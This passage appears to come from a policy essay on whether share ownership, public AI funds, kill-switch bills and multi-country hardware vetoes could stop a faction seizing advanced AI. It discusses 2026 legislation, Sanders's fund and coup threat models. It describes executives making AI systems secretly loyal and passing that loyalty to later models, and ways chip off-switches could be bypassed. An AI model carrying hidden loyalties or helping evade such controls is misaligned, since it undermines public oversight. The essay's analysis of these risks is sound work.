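According to NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'*, two American bills of 2026 differ on who could shut down an AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency, while Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control with the companies. Both bills are meant for AI that escapes human control. Against a faction, they would rely on officials and company leaders, who are among the people most likely to belong to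 one. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an Emergency Button bill on 16 September. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it is unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

People inside a data centre may be able to shut it down without a special switch. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that stopping a single site could be "trivially easy", for example by cutting its power or internet connection. Stopping a site from outside is much harder. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to a runaway AI system quickly. In two recent events, on-site backup power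 kept data centres running after they were disconnected from the grid. Technicians and guards may therefore have more physical control than millions of shareholders, and a faction would try to replace or win over those few people first.

### A hardware veto for several countries

The jointly controlled kill switch that Bostrom imagines would give foreign countries physical control without stationing anyone in the building. They could use it to resist if the United States nationalised an AI company or expropriated its investors. The veto would work as follows:

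1. Each of *M* countries receives its own cryptographic key, a secret number that lets it sign messages.
2. At regular intervals, each country that is content with how the United States is behaving signs a message and sends it to the American data centres. Nobody without the key should be able to forge the signature.
3. The data centres count the valid messages. If at least *N* have arrived, they keep running until the next deadline.
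4. If fewer than *N* have arrived, they halt. They start again when enough countries are satisfied that the United States is respecting their contractual rights.

The machines stop when messages fail to arrive, so nobody has to order them to stop. Petrie (2025) uses the same principle in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, a design for AI chips that work only while someone keeps renewing their authorisation. He explains that an "off" signal may never reach chips that somebody has disconnected from the internet and shielded.

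Suppose nine countries hold keys and the data centres need signed messages from four of them to keep running. If five countries refuse to sign, the other four can still keep the machines running, but a sixth refusal leaves only three messages and the machines halt. In general, if *M* countries hold keys and *N* messages are needed, it takes *M* − *N* + 1 refusals to halt the machines, which here is 9 − 4 + 1 = 6. This matches Bostrom's example, in which no single country can stop the data centres but any two-thirds of them can.

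With these numbers, a faction needs only four of the nine countries to keep signing, so it could buy off or threaten those four and ignore the rest. If the data centres required seven messages, the faction would need seven countries, but any three could then halt the machines for reasons of their own. With nine keys, the number of countries a faction needs and the number that can halt the machines always add up to ten, so a rule that forces the faction to win over more countries also lets a smaller group abuse the veto.

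#### Who could bypass it

The data centres would be on American territory, so the American government could try to remove the lock. This would be easy if the lock were on the building's power supply, but much harder if there were one inside every chip. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers it economically implausible for even a powerful state to alter thousands of chips one by one. He worries more about a state putting a hidden flaw into a whole production run during design or manufacture. The United States would be well placed to do this because American companies design most AI chips.

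Ansari argues that hardware of this kind, like nuclear inspections, needs to reveal tampering more than to make it impossible. That suits a treaty between governments that fear being caught, but a faction that has openly seized the data centres has less reason to care whether its tampering leaves evidence.

The technology is also far from ready. Ansari says off-switches in chips need more research and development. He considers cryptographic control by several parties speculative, with no prototype, and finds no detailed design for dividing the power to disable chips among several countries. He cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough. A faction that acted before then would face no veto, and even afterwards it might still have older chips without the lock.

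Some proposals apply the veto to training instead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would require several parties to sign before a large training run could begin. This might keep a faction from building a stronger system, but it would not stop the faction from using an existing one.

#### False alarms and blackmail

Requiring six refusals makes an accidental shutdown unlikely if the countries' failures are unrelated. If each country accidentally missed 5 per cent of deadlines, six or more of the nine would miss the same one about once in a million deadlines. If the data centres needed all nine messages, they would halt at 37 per cent of deadlines. But one cyberattack or damaged cable could block messages from many countries at once. Petrie suggests authorisations that last for days, to give people time to restore communication or carry the messages by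 hand. Such authorisations would also give a faction several days of computing after the countries refused to sign.

Countries could also lose their keys. Petrie warns that chips would stop working permanently if an attacker destroyed every key that could authorise them. In the example, permanently losing six of the nine keys would have the same effect. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that a faction could steal.

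Even a short halt could harm companies and public services that ran on the same machines. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that losing a model could disrupt businesses' work overnight. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that chips without a current authorisation could fall back to a restricted mode that allows small computations or already approved uses. They expect this to be very difficult to build at first. A restricted mode would reduce the harm from a false alarm, but it would also leave a faction with some working AI.

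Countries might also halt the machines, or threaten to, when nobody has attempted a seizure. Six governments could demand cheaper access to American AI or a share of its technology. A country with its own AI companies might want to slow down their American competitors. Aarne and Petrie discuss the risk that some states could hold a whole system hostage by refusing to sign, but they also see an advantage in mutual vetoes. If each bloc could disable much of the other's computing power, a bloc that was falling behind could press the leader to slow down or share its technology. Unlike Bostrom's one-way veto, this arrangement would expose a bloc that threatened a shutdown to retaliation.

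#### Whose interests it protects

Only governments hold keys in Bostrom's scheme. A German pensioner with AI shares in her retirement fund would depend on the German government to refuse to sign, and it might prefer to sign in exchange for a trade agreement. An American shareholder would depend entirely on foreign governments, which don't answer to him. A faction could compensate the governments that hold keys and leave private owners with nothing.

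The veto also applies equally to a lawful nationalisation and a coup. If American voters chose to nationalise an AI company and pay a fair price for it, six foreign governments could still halt its data centres. But if a chief executive secretly made the company's systems loyal to himself while still paying dividends and honouring every contract, those governments would see no reason to stop signing. The veto is much better suited to stopping an open American expropriation of foreign investors than a hidden seizure from within the company.

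### The case that income can last without control

Trammell and Ho also give reasons to think that people could keep their income without any of these mechanisms. Almost every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour is not considered very valuable, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. If recipients needed economic power to keep their payments, these transfers should be much more fragile than they are.

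They argue that taxpayers enforce the system on one another. When a rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others in effect organise against him, because their taxes fund the courts and officials who make him pay. The others keep paying partly because they would be punished if they stopped. An arrangement like this could in principle continue after nearly everyone had stopped working.

The existing transfers are good evidence that a person can keep an income without being productive, but weaker evidence that a whole population could. Pensioners can vote, and they have allies whose labour is still needed, because the workers who support them expect to grow old themselves. The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that people in power will have less incentive to care about humans once AI can do their work.

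A seizure would also disrupt enforcement of the payments. Trammell and Ho admit that a shock, or a renegotiation among the wealthy, could upset an arrangement that depends on everyone expecting everyone else to comply. A faction that controlled the courts and tax offices could excuse its members from paying and decide who received the money. Even if it kept paying pensions, the recipients would lose any say over who governed them.

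## Whether a public fund would check the companies or strengthen the executive

Millions of small shareholders are hard to organise, but a public fund could hold shares for all of them and vote those shares as one block. It could also employ people to watch the companies, and could put directors on their boards. Whoever ran the fund would have these powers, and in most designs the government appoints that person. American politicians and AI companies proposed several public stakes in 2026, which differ most in who would control the votes.

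### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" in April. As Boston 25 News reports in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, the fund would invest in a handful of assets and pay the returns directly to people, including those who own no investments. That would give citizens a right to income, but it would not settle who votes the fund's shares.

According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), President Donald Trump told reporters in early June that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss federal stakes, so that the public "essentially becomes a partner". Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for this existed. Later that month Trump made the remark quoted in the title of Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026), an article about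 his plans for government stakes.

On 18 June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most detailed proposal, a bill that would put half the shares of every large AI company into a federal fund. Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported a much smaller plan. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that each leading AI company give 5 per cent of its equity to an American sovereign fund.

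Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a fund of its own in October. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the company would put 5 per cent of its shares into an entity it wholly owns, and that its board could add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rose by half above a baseline. Members of the public would have no claim on the fund, so it is closer to philanthropy than a public stake. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that Anthropic should give the shares directly to the public, then promised one SpaceX share to "every kid in America".

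In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had mentioned another form of individual ownership, "universal capital accounts". In an essay that Roll Call quotes, he wrote that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, many people would need long-term income support, which these accounts or a basic income could provide. He was writing about replacing wages and did not offer the accounts as a defence against a seizure of control.

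Public unease about AI helps explain the timing. The National cites an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. But the question was about the technology, and someone who wants AI to slow down may not want to own a share in it.

### Half of every class of shares

Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), would tax any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. It covers data centres, chips and other computing equipment, large AI models and advanced robotics. A company that also did other business would have to separate its AI operations within 90 days.

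Companies would pay the tax in newly issued shares. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, explains in *An End to AI Competition?* that a company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more, rather than hand over 50 existing ones, which would halve every existing holder's stake. The tax would also apply to later share issues, including shares for staff, so a company could not shrink the government's half by issuing more.

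The Treasury would receive new shares of each class in proportion to those already outstanding. This matters a great deal where founders hold supervoting shares. In Bostrom's example, the founders cast two million of the three million votes. Under the bill, the fund would get a million new shares with one vote each and 2,000 with a thousand votes each. It would then hold three million of six million votes, and the founders' share of the vote would fall from two-thirds to one-third. Neither the founders nor anyone else could win a majority of all the votes without the fund.

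An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury, would cast the fund's votes and use them to elect as many directors as it could. The president would have to nominate four of its seven members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the other three from the Speaker of the House's lists. The Senate would confirm the nominees. No more than four members could belong to one party. Members would serve five-year terms and could not own shares in the companies.

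The bill also authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's average market value each year on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. Congress would still have to pass a law each year to release the money and decide how much of it went to people in cash. Until it did, citizens would have no legal claim to a payment.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

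By August the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) listed a single sponsor for the bill and no action after the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee on 18 June. If both chambers have not passed the bill when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

He would do so in a much friendlier Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres heavily influenced their choice. However, overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for laws on data centres, model safety and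 workers' welfare, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

When TIME asked Trump whether the government might invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. He called for a sovereign wealth fund in a February 2025 executive order, but the policy analyst Tad DeHaven points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that such an order cannot create one. A president who likes public stakes and a Congress that wants public control could conceivably agree on a smaller fund, but they would then have to settle who votes its shares.

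### What each person would get

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 50% stake in the companies would be worth $7 trillion. The table divides that sum and two smaller ones among about 340 million Americans.

| Public stake | Total value | Capital per person | Payment per person each year |
|---|---|---|---|
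| Half of the large AI companies, on Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 at 5 per cent |
| 5 per cent of companies worth $16 trillion | $800 billion | $2,350 | $94 at 4 per cent |
| 5 per cent of OpenAI, valued at $850 billion | $42.5 billion | $125 | $5 at 4 per cent |

The middle row is slightly generous, because Sanders's estimate implies companies worth $14 trillion. None of these sums would make anybody rich.

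Even the largest payment may be hard to deliver. Sanders told reporters the money would come from dividends and acknowledged that many AI companies do not yet make a profit (Roll Call). A company also has to pay the same dividend on every share in a class. For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders own the other half.

The payments would also rise and fall with the market. The senator's office says the companies would bear any losses, not the federal government. The government would have invested no money of its own, but the fund would bear half of any fall in the companies' value. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days in November, when its chief executive resigned (Lau and colleagues). If a fund had owned half of Nvidia and the price had stayed down, the yearly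 payment would have dropped by about $74 a person.

Hardly anyone would take a risk to protect $94 a year, which is less than a day's pay for most American workers. But if the payment were $1,030 per person, a family of four would receive over $4,000, enough to influence how they vote and perhaps to bring some people onto the streets if it stopped. That is still a small sum compared with losing a career or going to prison. The engineers and officers whose help a faction needs are mostly well paid, so the payment would give them even less reason to refuse to help.

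People also would not see the stake as $20,600 of their own, because they could not sell it, borrow against it or leave it to their children. They would notice a seizure mainly if the payments stopped, and a faction could continue the payments with $350 billion a year from the companies it had seized. Another $350 billion a year would double them. A public fund large enough to give people something to defend would therefore also give a faction a way to buy them off, using payment details the fund already held.

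### The case for public votes

Supporters of the bill emphasize control more than money. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that a handful of billionaires now decide the future of AI with virtually no democratic input. He says the government could use its voting shares and equal representation on each board to block decisions that hurt citizens. He told reporters that his plan goes further than Altman's because it gives the public "the ability to stand up and say no" (Roll Call).

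A public fund with seats on company boards would remedy several weaknesses of small shareholders as a deterrent. Small shareholders learn about a company from its public reports, but a director can ask to see contracts, security arrangements and the results of internal tests. The fund could also decide how to vote in an afternoon, because four commissioners would have to agree rather than millions of people. If its directors suspected that a chief executive was making AI systems secretly loyal to himself, they could demand an investigation or press for his dismissal while he still needed the company's cooperation.

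The Senate bill would also protect directors who put safety ahead of profit. It would require the fund's representatives to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this costs shareholders money, and nobody could sue them for doing so. A director who voted against a lucrative but dangerous military contract would not have to defend the decision as good business. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, so outsiders could see whether it was using its voting power.

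With half the votes, the fund could block decisions more easily than it could make them. If the founders and all the other shareholders voted together, they could tie with the fund, which might then be unable to remove a chief executive they supported. Directors also depend on management for most of what they know. A few engineers could hide a secret loyalty from the board as easily as from the public, unless the directors had technical staff with access to the systems. Public votes would therefore do much more to restrain an executive who needs the board's approval than one who can act without telling the board.

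### The case that the fund would serve a president

DeHaven, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a government that owns part of an AI company cannot regulate it neutrally. The government also buys from the company, taxes and investigates it, and can sue, prosecute or subsidise it (Leddy). The American Action Forum expects companies to compete for the White House's favour instead of for customers, and says fear of retribution could change how even the private directors vote. Both organisations oppose state ownership in general, and their main concerns here are favouritism and lost innovation. But a president who wanted to capture AI would use the same pressure.

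A public stake could make the government too lenient as well as too powerful. If a safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by a tenth, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion and the yearly payment would fall by about $103 a person. Legislators would have to explain the smaller payment to their voters. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle for profitability. This would explain why companies might voluntarily offer a 5 per cent stake.

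The greater danger is that the fund would remove one of the two vetoes that Bostrom relies on. If the government elects half of the company's directors, the same person may be able to consent for both the company and the government.

#### Whether the president could dismiss the commissioners

Sanders's bill tries to prevent this by letting the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down the same words in the law that protected members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law (*Trump v. Slaughter*, 2026). The Court held 6–3 that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise executive power.

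The decision does not settle what would happen to the AI commission. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the Court declined to define executive power completely, and that on the same day it upheld similar protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history. Lawyers for the commission could argue that it would only be voting shares, as any investor does. But the Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. The commission's protection looks weak because it would pursue five goals set by Congress inside private companies.

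If the president can dismiss commissioners, he needs to dismiss very few to control the fund. Suppose three of the seven support him and four do not. Dismissing two of the four would give his supporters a three-to-two majority. The Senate could refuse to confirm replacements, but he would not need any, because the bill sets no quorum (a minimum number of commissioners who must be present for the commission to act).

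The lists of candidates also offer limited protection. The leaders of the Senate majority and the House submit them, and minority leaders have no say. A party that held the White House and both chambers would therefore choose every name. Because only four of the seven members could belong to the same party, it would have to pick three from outside, but these could be independents who agreed with the president. After November's elections, the president's opponents would submit the lists, so this safeguard would be much stronger for the next two years than it would have been for the last two.

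The clause that protects conscientious directors from lawsuits would also protect directors who simply follow orders. If a president's appointees told a company to give the security services special access to its models, they could describe this as a public safety measure. Private shareholders could not then challenge the decision on the ground that it pursued public safety at their expense.

#### How much a stake would add to the president's power

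A president can already put heavy pressure on AI companies without owning any shares. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) describes two cases from that year. In February Anthropic refused contract terms that the Department of Defense wanted. The defence secretary responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, and announced that the military's other contractors could not do business with it. In June the commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and in practice it had to withdraw them from everyone.

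Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back, but by 23 November it had given way to private pressure from Trump and his vice-president and reinstated him (Lau and colleagues).

These cases weaken the critics' argument in one respect, because the government already has some of the influence they fear a public stake would give it. But a stake would also let the government vote to replace directors without giving a reason. A federal court was able to block the measures against Anthropic in February because the government was using legal powers that have limits. If the government had held half of Anthropic's votes then, officials could have tried to replace the company's leaders instead of punishing it from outside, and a court might have had nothing to block.

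### What governments have taken in practice

The existing American stakes fall well short of Sanders's plan. In a 2025 agreement, the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of Intel's common stock and received no board seat (CoinGape). Asked about this deal, Trump said he might do the same with AI companies. Such a stake gives the Treasury a financial interest in the company, but officials cannot attend board meetings or outvote the other owners.

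The government also has a "golden share" in US Steel, which the American Action Forum says it acquired as a condition of the company's merger with Nippon Steel. A golden share lets its holder veto certain decisions, such as closing a plant or moving the headquarters, however little the share is worth. A citizen might expect a dividend from a stake like the one in Intel but not from a golden share, which gives officials more say over the company. The Forum counts direct federal positions in more than a dozen companies, so officials now have some experience of negotiating such rights one company at a time, without a general law specifying which rights they may take.

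Canada has gone further with an AI developer than the United States has. Its government will invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, in a funding round valuing the company at more than $20 billion (Bloomberg's *Canada's Sovereign Wealth Fund to Start Its Retail Offering in 2027*, 2026). At that valuation, the stake would be less than 6 per cent, or about C$39 per Canadian. BetaKit's *Finance Minister calls Cohere the "poster child" for government investment* (2026) reports that some experts object to the deal's opaque terms. The opacity matters for capture as well as for value, because the public cannot judge how much power a government has gained over a company without knowing what rights came with the shares.

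The Cohere investment is a model for the new Canada Strong Fund, which will buy shares in Canadian companies. Individuals will be able to buy notes from the fund that give them a share of any gains and return their original money if the fund does badly. This is sensible protection for small savers, but it removes most of their reason to defend the companies. If a faction seized every company in the fund, a saver who had put in C$1,000 would lose only the hoped-for gain, as long as the government still honoured its guarantee.

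### Designs that would change the answer

If every American held AI shares personally, a president could not dismiss the shareholders as he can a commissioner. A faction in the government would have to take over or freeze hundreds of millions of accounts to get the votes that Sanders's bill would concentrate in one office. That would be easier if the Treasury or a single broker kept all the accounts, so several independent firms should hold them. The National notes that Musk could deliver his SpaceX shares through Trump Accounts, a federal programme of investment accounts for children. At $146 a share, the gift would be worth about $10.7 billion. A parent or an account manager would presumably have to vote each child's share. Individual ownership makes it harder for the executive to take control, but it gives up the main advantage of a fund, which is that it can act as a single shareholder.

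A public fund that held only non-voting shares could neither help a president take over a company nor restrain its founders. In Bostrom's example, the founders would keep two million of the three million votes, however many non-voting shares the company issued to the public.

A veto limited to listed decisions lies between these extremes. The law could require the fund's consent before a company changed its charter, moved its most capable models to another owner or removed an outside auditor. The fund could then block some steps towards capture but could not give the company orders. A president could still abuse the veto by refusing consent until the company did him a favour, but he could not use it to appoint a loyal chief executive.

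**Votes passed through to citizens.** The fund could ask each citizen how to vote their portion of the shares. Most would probably not reply, so the rule for unanswered requests matters more than the principle. Suppose the fund has three million of a company's six million votes, the founders have two million, and one citizen in ten sends instructions:

- If the commission casts the other 2.7 million votes itself, it still controls 45 per cent of the company, and little has changed.
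- If nobody casts them, only 3.3 million votes remain. The founders' two million are then a 61 per cent majority, so they are back in control.
- If the fund casts them in the same proportions as the instructions it received, a tenth of the population directs the whole block. An organised campaign by the company, or by a president's supporters, could then win with a small turnout.

The last rule seems the best of the three against capture, because it keeps the block intact and prevents any single official from directing it. It would need secure voting and some protection against a company using its own AI to persuade citizens.

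The commissioners in Sanders's proposal would all serve five-year terms that begin at about the same time, so one president could replace them all at once. If seven trustees instead served fourteen-year terms, with one term ending every two years, a president would normally appoint two in a four-year term. This would limit the president's control only if he could not dismiss the other five.

The Congressional Research Service suggests safeguards that may survive the Supreme Court's decision. Congress could set a quorum or require more than a simple majority. If every vote needed five commissioners and no party could have more than four, one party could not act alone. The law would have to specify five commissioners rather than five-sevenths of those still in office, because otherwise the president could evade the requirement by dismissing opponents. However, both safeguards work by stopping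 the fund from voting, and when its three million votes go unused, the founders again have two-thirds of the rest. A president allied with the founders could therefore dismiss enough commissioners to stop the fund from voting.

A president would have less power over trustees who are not federal officials. State governments, pension funds and universities could each appoint some of them. Wilf-Townsend similarly prefers outside organisations as safety auditors because a president could not fire their leaders, though he warns that the courts may limit how much public power the government can hand to private bodies. He also points out that outside auditors can fail. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors whom factories chose and paid systematically under-reported pollution, and they became more accurate when somebody else assigned and paid them. Trustees should therefore have no income from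 the companies whose shares they vote.

**Payouts fixed in law.** A permanent law could set the payment by formula and make it automatic, instead of leaving Congress to decide each year. Politicians could not then raise the payment before an election or withhold it from their opponents. The amount would still depend on the companies' value unless the formula smoothed it over several years. Citizens could also sue for a missing payment, which they cannot do under Sanders's bill until Congress releases the money. However, if a faction took control of the companies and left the formula alone, payments would arrive as usual, and citizens might not notice from them that anything had changed.

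## The view that shares will not matter once AI replaces workers and soldiers

A vote, a lawsuit or a public fund restrains a faction only if other people act on the result. When a board dismisses a chief executive, the bank stops accepting his signature, the guards take back his pass and the engineers turn to his successor for instructions. If AI systems did all of those jobs and obeyed only him, he could ignore the board's resolution and decide what the shareholders' shares were worth.

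On this view, ownership has always depended on force, and ordinary people had some say over how rulers used force because they supplied it. A ruler needed soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to pay taxes, and if enough of them refused, they could stop him. A faction with capable, obedient AI would need few of these people, so it could ignore shareholders along with everyone else.

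*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives an ancient precedent for weapons changing who holds power. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have the best weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, so mass infantry replaced the charioteers, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. Autonomous weapons commanded by a few people could have the opposite effect.

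The argument is about AI much more capable than today's, so someone could accept it and still want shareholders to use their votes before such AI arrives.

### Three ways to need fewer people

"AI-Enabled Coups", a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. The report describes three ways advanced AI could remove this protection.

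An army might replace soldiers with robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which they should obey when the two conflict. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup. The head of state is often already the lawful commander, officers may not trust a machine to judge whether an order is legal, and the threat of war could rush the decision. A coup would not require a fully automated army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

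A chief executive whose AI systems do the company's research could have them make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could pass the loyalty on to later ones, including those that run weapons. Military inspectors might miss it, especially if the company understood AI much better than they did. Today this would be very hard to hide, because people would have to do a lot of technical work.

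A few people could control much stronger AI than anyone else has. Rising costs may leave only a few companies able to build the best systems, and companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI speeds up AI research, a head start of a few months could give a company far stronger AI than its rivals have. Executives or officials might then keep the strongest system for themselves on security grounds, which would give them the equivalent of millions of expert strategists and hackers that their opponents lacked.

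Shareholders are badly placed to prevent most of this. They cannot object to a secret loyalty that trained inspectors have missed. They may also profit from exclusive access, because a company with a long lead over its rivals can charge more. The public could debate the rules for an army's robots, but legislators and voters would decide them, and shareholders would get no extra votes in elections.

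### What the remedies leave out

Forethought recommends rules for AI, technical measures to enforce them, and ways to give more people information and influence. It says AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone build secret loyalties into AI. Armies should use AI from several independent developers, and no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Outside auditors should examine models and their training data, and security should be strong enough to stop even an AI company's own executives.

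The report does not recommend spreading share ownership. Its closest recommendation is that AI companies have strong, independent boards, which shareholders might help elect. The report also says employees should keep their influence after AI could replace them, but it means influence through their work rather than their shares. The omission makes sense because the report's remedies give people information, access or a veto, and a right to income provides none of these.

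Shareholders could still help bring about the remedies by electing directors who would let auditors examine the company's models, or by voting out directors who gave the chief executive unmonitored access. The report suggests that many would-be plotters would seize power only if an easy chance came along, so modest obstacles might prevent most attempts. But the obstacles have to be in place before AI can help much with a coup, so shareholders would have to pay for them while the danger still looked speculative.

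### Why a ruler who needs fewer supporters pays fewer people

Selectorate theory explains how a ruler's need for support affects whom he pays. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone who has a say, at least in principle, in who rules. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. It may be millions of voters in a democracy or a few hundred officers under a military dictator.

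Suppose a ruler has £1 billion to spend. He can give it to his supporters as cash or build hospitals worth £500 to every citizen. If he needs five million supporters, the cash comes to £200 each, so they prefer the hospitals, which also benefit everyone else. If he needs only 1,000 supporters, the cash comes to £1 million each, so they prefer the cash.

The ruler may not have to spend the whole £1 billion. Suppose he chose his 1,000 supporters from a million eligible people, and a rival would choose 1,000 at random from the same million. A supporter who deserts to the rival then has a one in a thousand chance of joining the new coalition. Supporters will therefore stay for much less than £1 million each, and the ruler can keep the difference.

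AI could shrink a ruler's coalition to the few people who control the AI systems. The ruler would then have no political need to pay anyone else, however many shares they held. He might keep paying their dividends out of goodwill or habit, or because stopping them was not worth the trouble.

A faction would also find it harder to buy people off with believable promises. Forethought points out that a faction could replace its own supporters with AI after it succeeds. A general who stands aside in return for promised wealth has to trust somebody who will soon have no use for him. If he realises this in time, he has a strong reason to refuse, perhaps stronger than any his shares give him. However, he may still give in if he expects the other generals to do so, because resisting alone could be fatal.

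### Governments that no longer live on wages

A government that taxes wages gains when its citizens are healthy, educated and productive. A rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil, gains much less from this. Drago and Laine expect AI to make many governments more like rentier states, because companies that had replaced their staff would still pay tax but the former staff would not. They report that corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country (mostly rich democracies) in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If the revenue of rich democracies starts to resemble that of the oil states, Drago and Laine would see this as a sign that governments are losing their financial reason to invest in people.

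Wide share ownership would not restore that reason. The government could tax citizens' dividends, but it could also collect the same money directly from the company. Unlike workers, who produce something the government would otherwise lose, small shareholders mostly receive what the company has already earned.

But oil states differ greatly in how they treat their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, two political scientists whom Drago and Laine cite, argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as happened in Oman.

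If Eibl and Hertog are right, the Omanis benefited because they could threaten their ruler, and they did not need to own the oil. Drago and Laine doubt that people could make such threats against a government with advanced AI, because it could detect most plots early and might use cheap drones to defeat an uprising.

Norway is the best counterexample. It had a stable democracy and a capable civil service long before it found oil, and its people have shared in the wealth. Norway's example and the pensions that rich countries pay to people who no longer work suggest that good institutions can outlast the economic reasons for them. But Norway's government still needed its people as soldiers, officials and workers after the country found oil, so its success doesn't show what would happen if a government stopped needing them.

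### Losing control without a coup

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no faction tried to take it. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because all three need people to function. As AI takes over more of the work, people lose the influence that came from being needed. Losses in one area can cause losses in another. For example, a company that has automated its work may spend more on lobbying and obtain laws that let it automate further.

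Deterrence cannot prevent AI from replacing workers, because there is nobody to deter. Wide ownership might speed up the change. Suppose ten million workers own all the large companies through their pension funds. Each company can raise its profits by replacing its staff, so the funds support doing so at every company. Each worker gains a little when other companies replace their staff, but loses his job when his own employer does. His dividends may leave him financially better off than his wages did, but he can no longer go on strike.

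*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* goes further and argues that people would eventually lose most of the capital as well. It compares them to the landed aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Within one or two centuries the aristocrats had become a minor force, in many countries without violence. The new wealth came from factories and railways, many of which newcomers built with little money from landowners. An index fund might not solve the problem today, because it buys established companies and misses many of the new ones where growth is fastest.

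Small losses add up quickly. If existing owners keep 99 per cent of their share of the economy in each round of growth and newcomers get the rest, the original owners have 37 per cent of their original share after 100 rounds. The essay's guess is that incumbents keep less than half per round, which would leave them with below 1 per cent after seven rounds.

But the newcomers in the Industrial Revolution were people. Humanity as a whole would lose its capital only if AI systems could own it or control it in practice. If the law allowed only humans to own companies, the newcomers' gains would go to other humans. The essay answers that managers already have more real control than investors, and AI managers who think faster and know more would have even more. People could remain the owners on paper long after they had stopped making decisions. *Dos Capital*, another essay, also objects to debating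 how to divide future wealth among people without asking whether people will still own it.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* is less pessimistic about living standards. It says nearly everyone might become much richer even as their part of the economy shrinks, and it expects people's political power to outlast their economic power. Shares could therefore be a very good investment and still give their owners little control.

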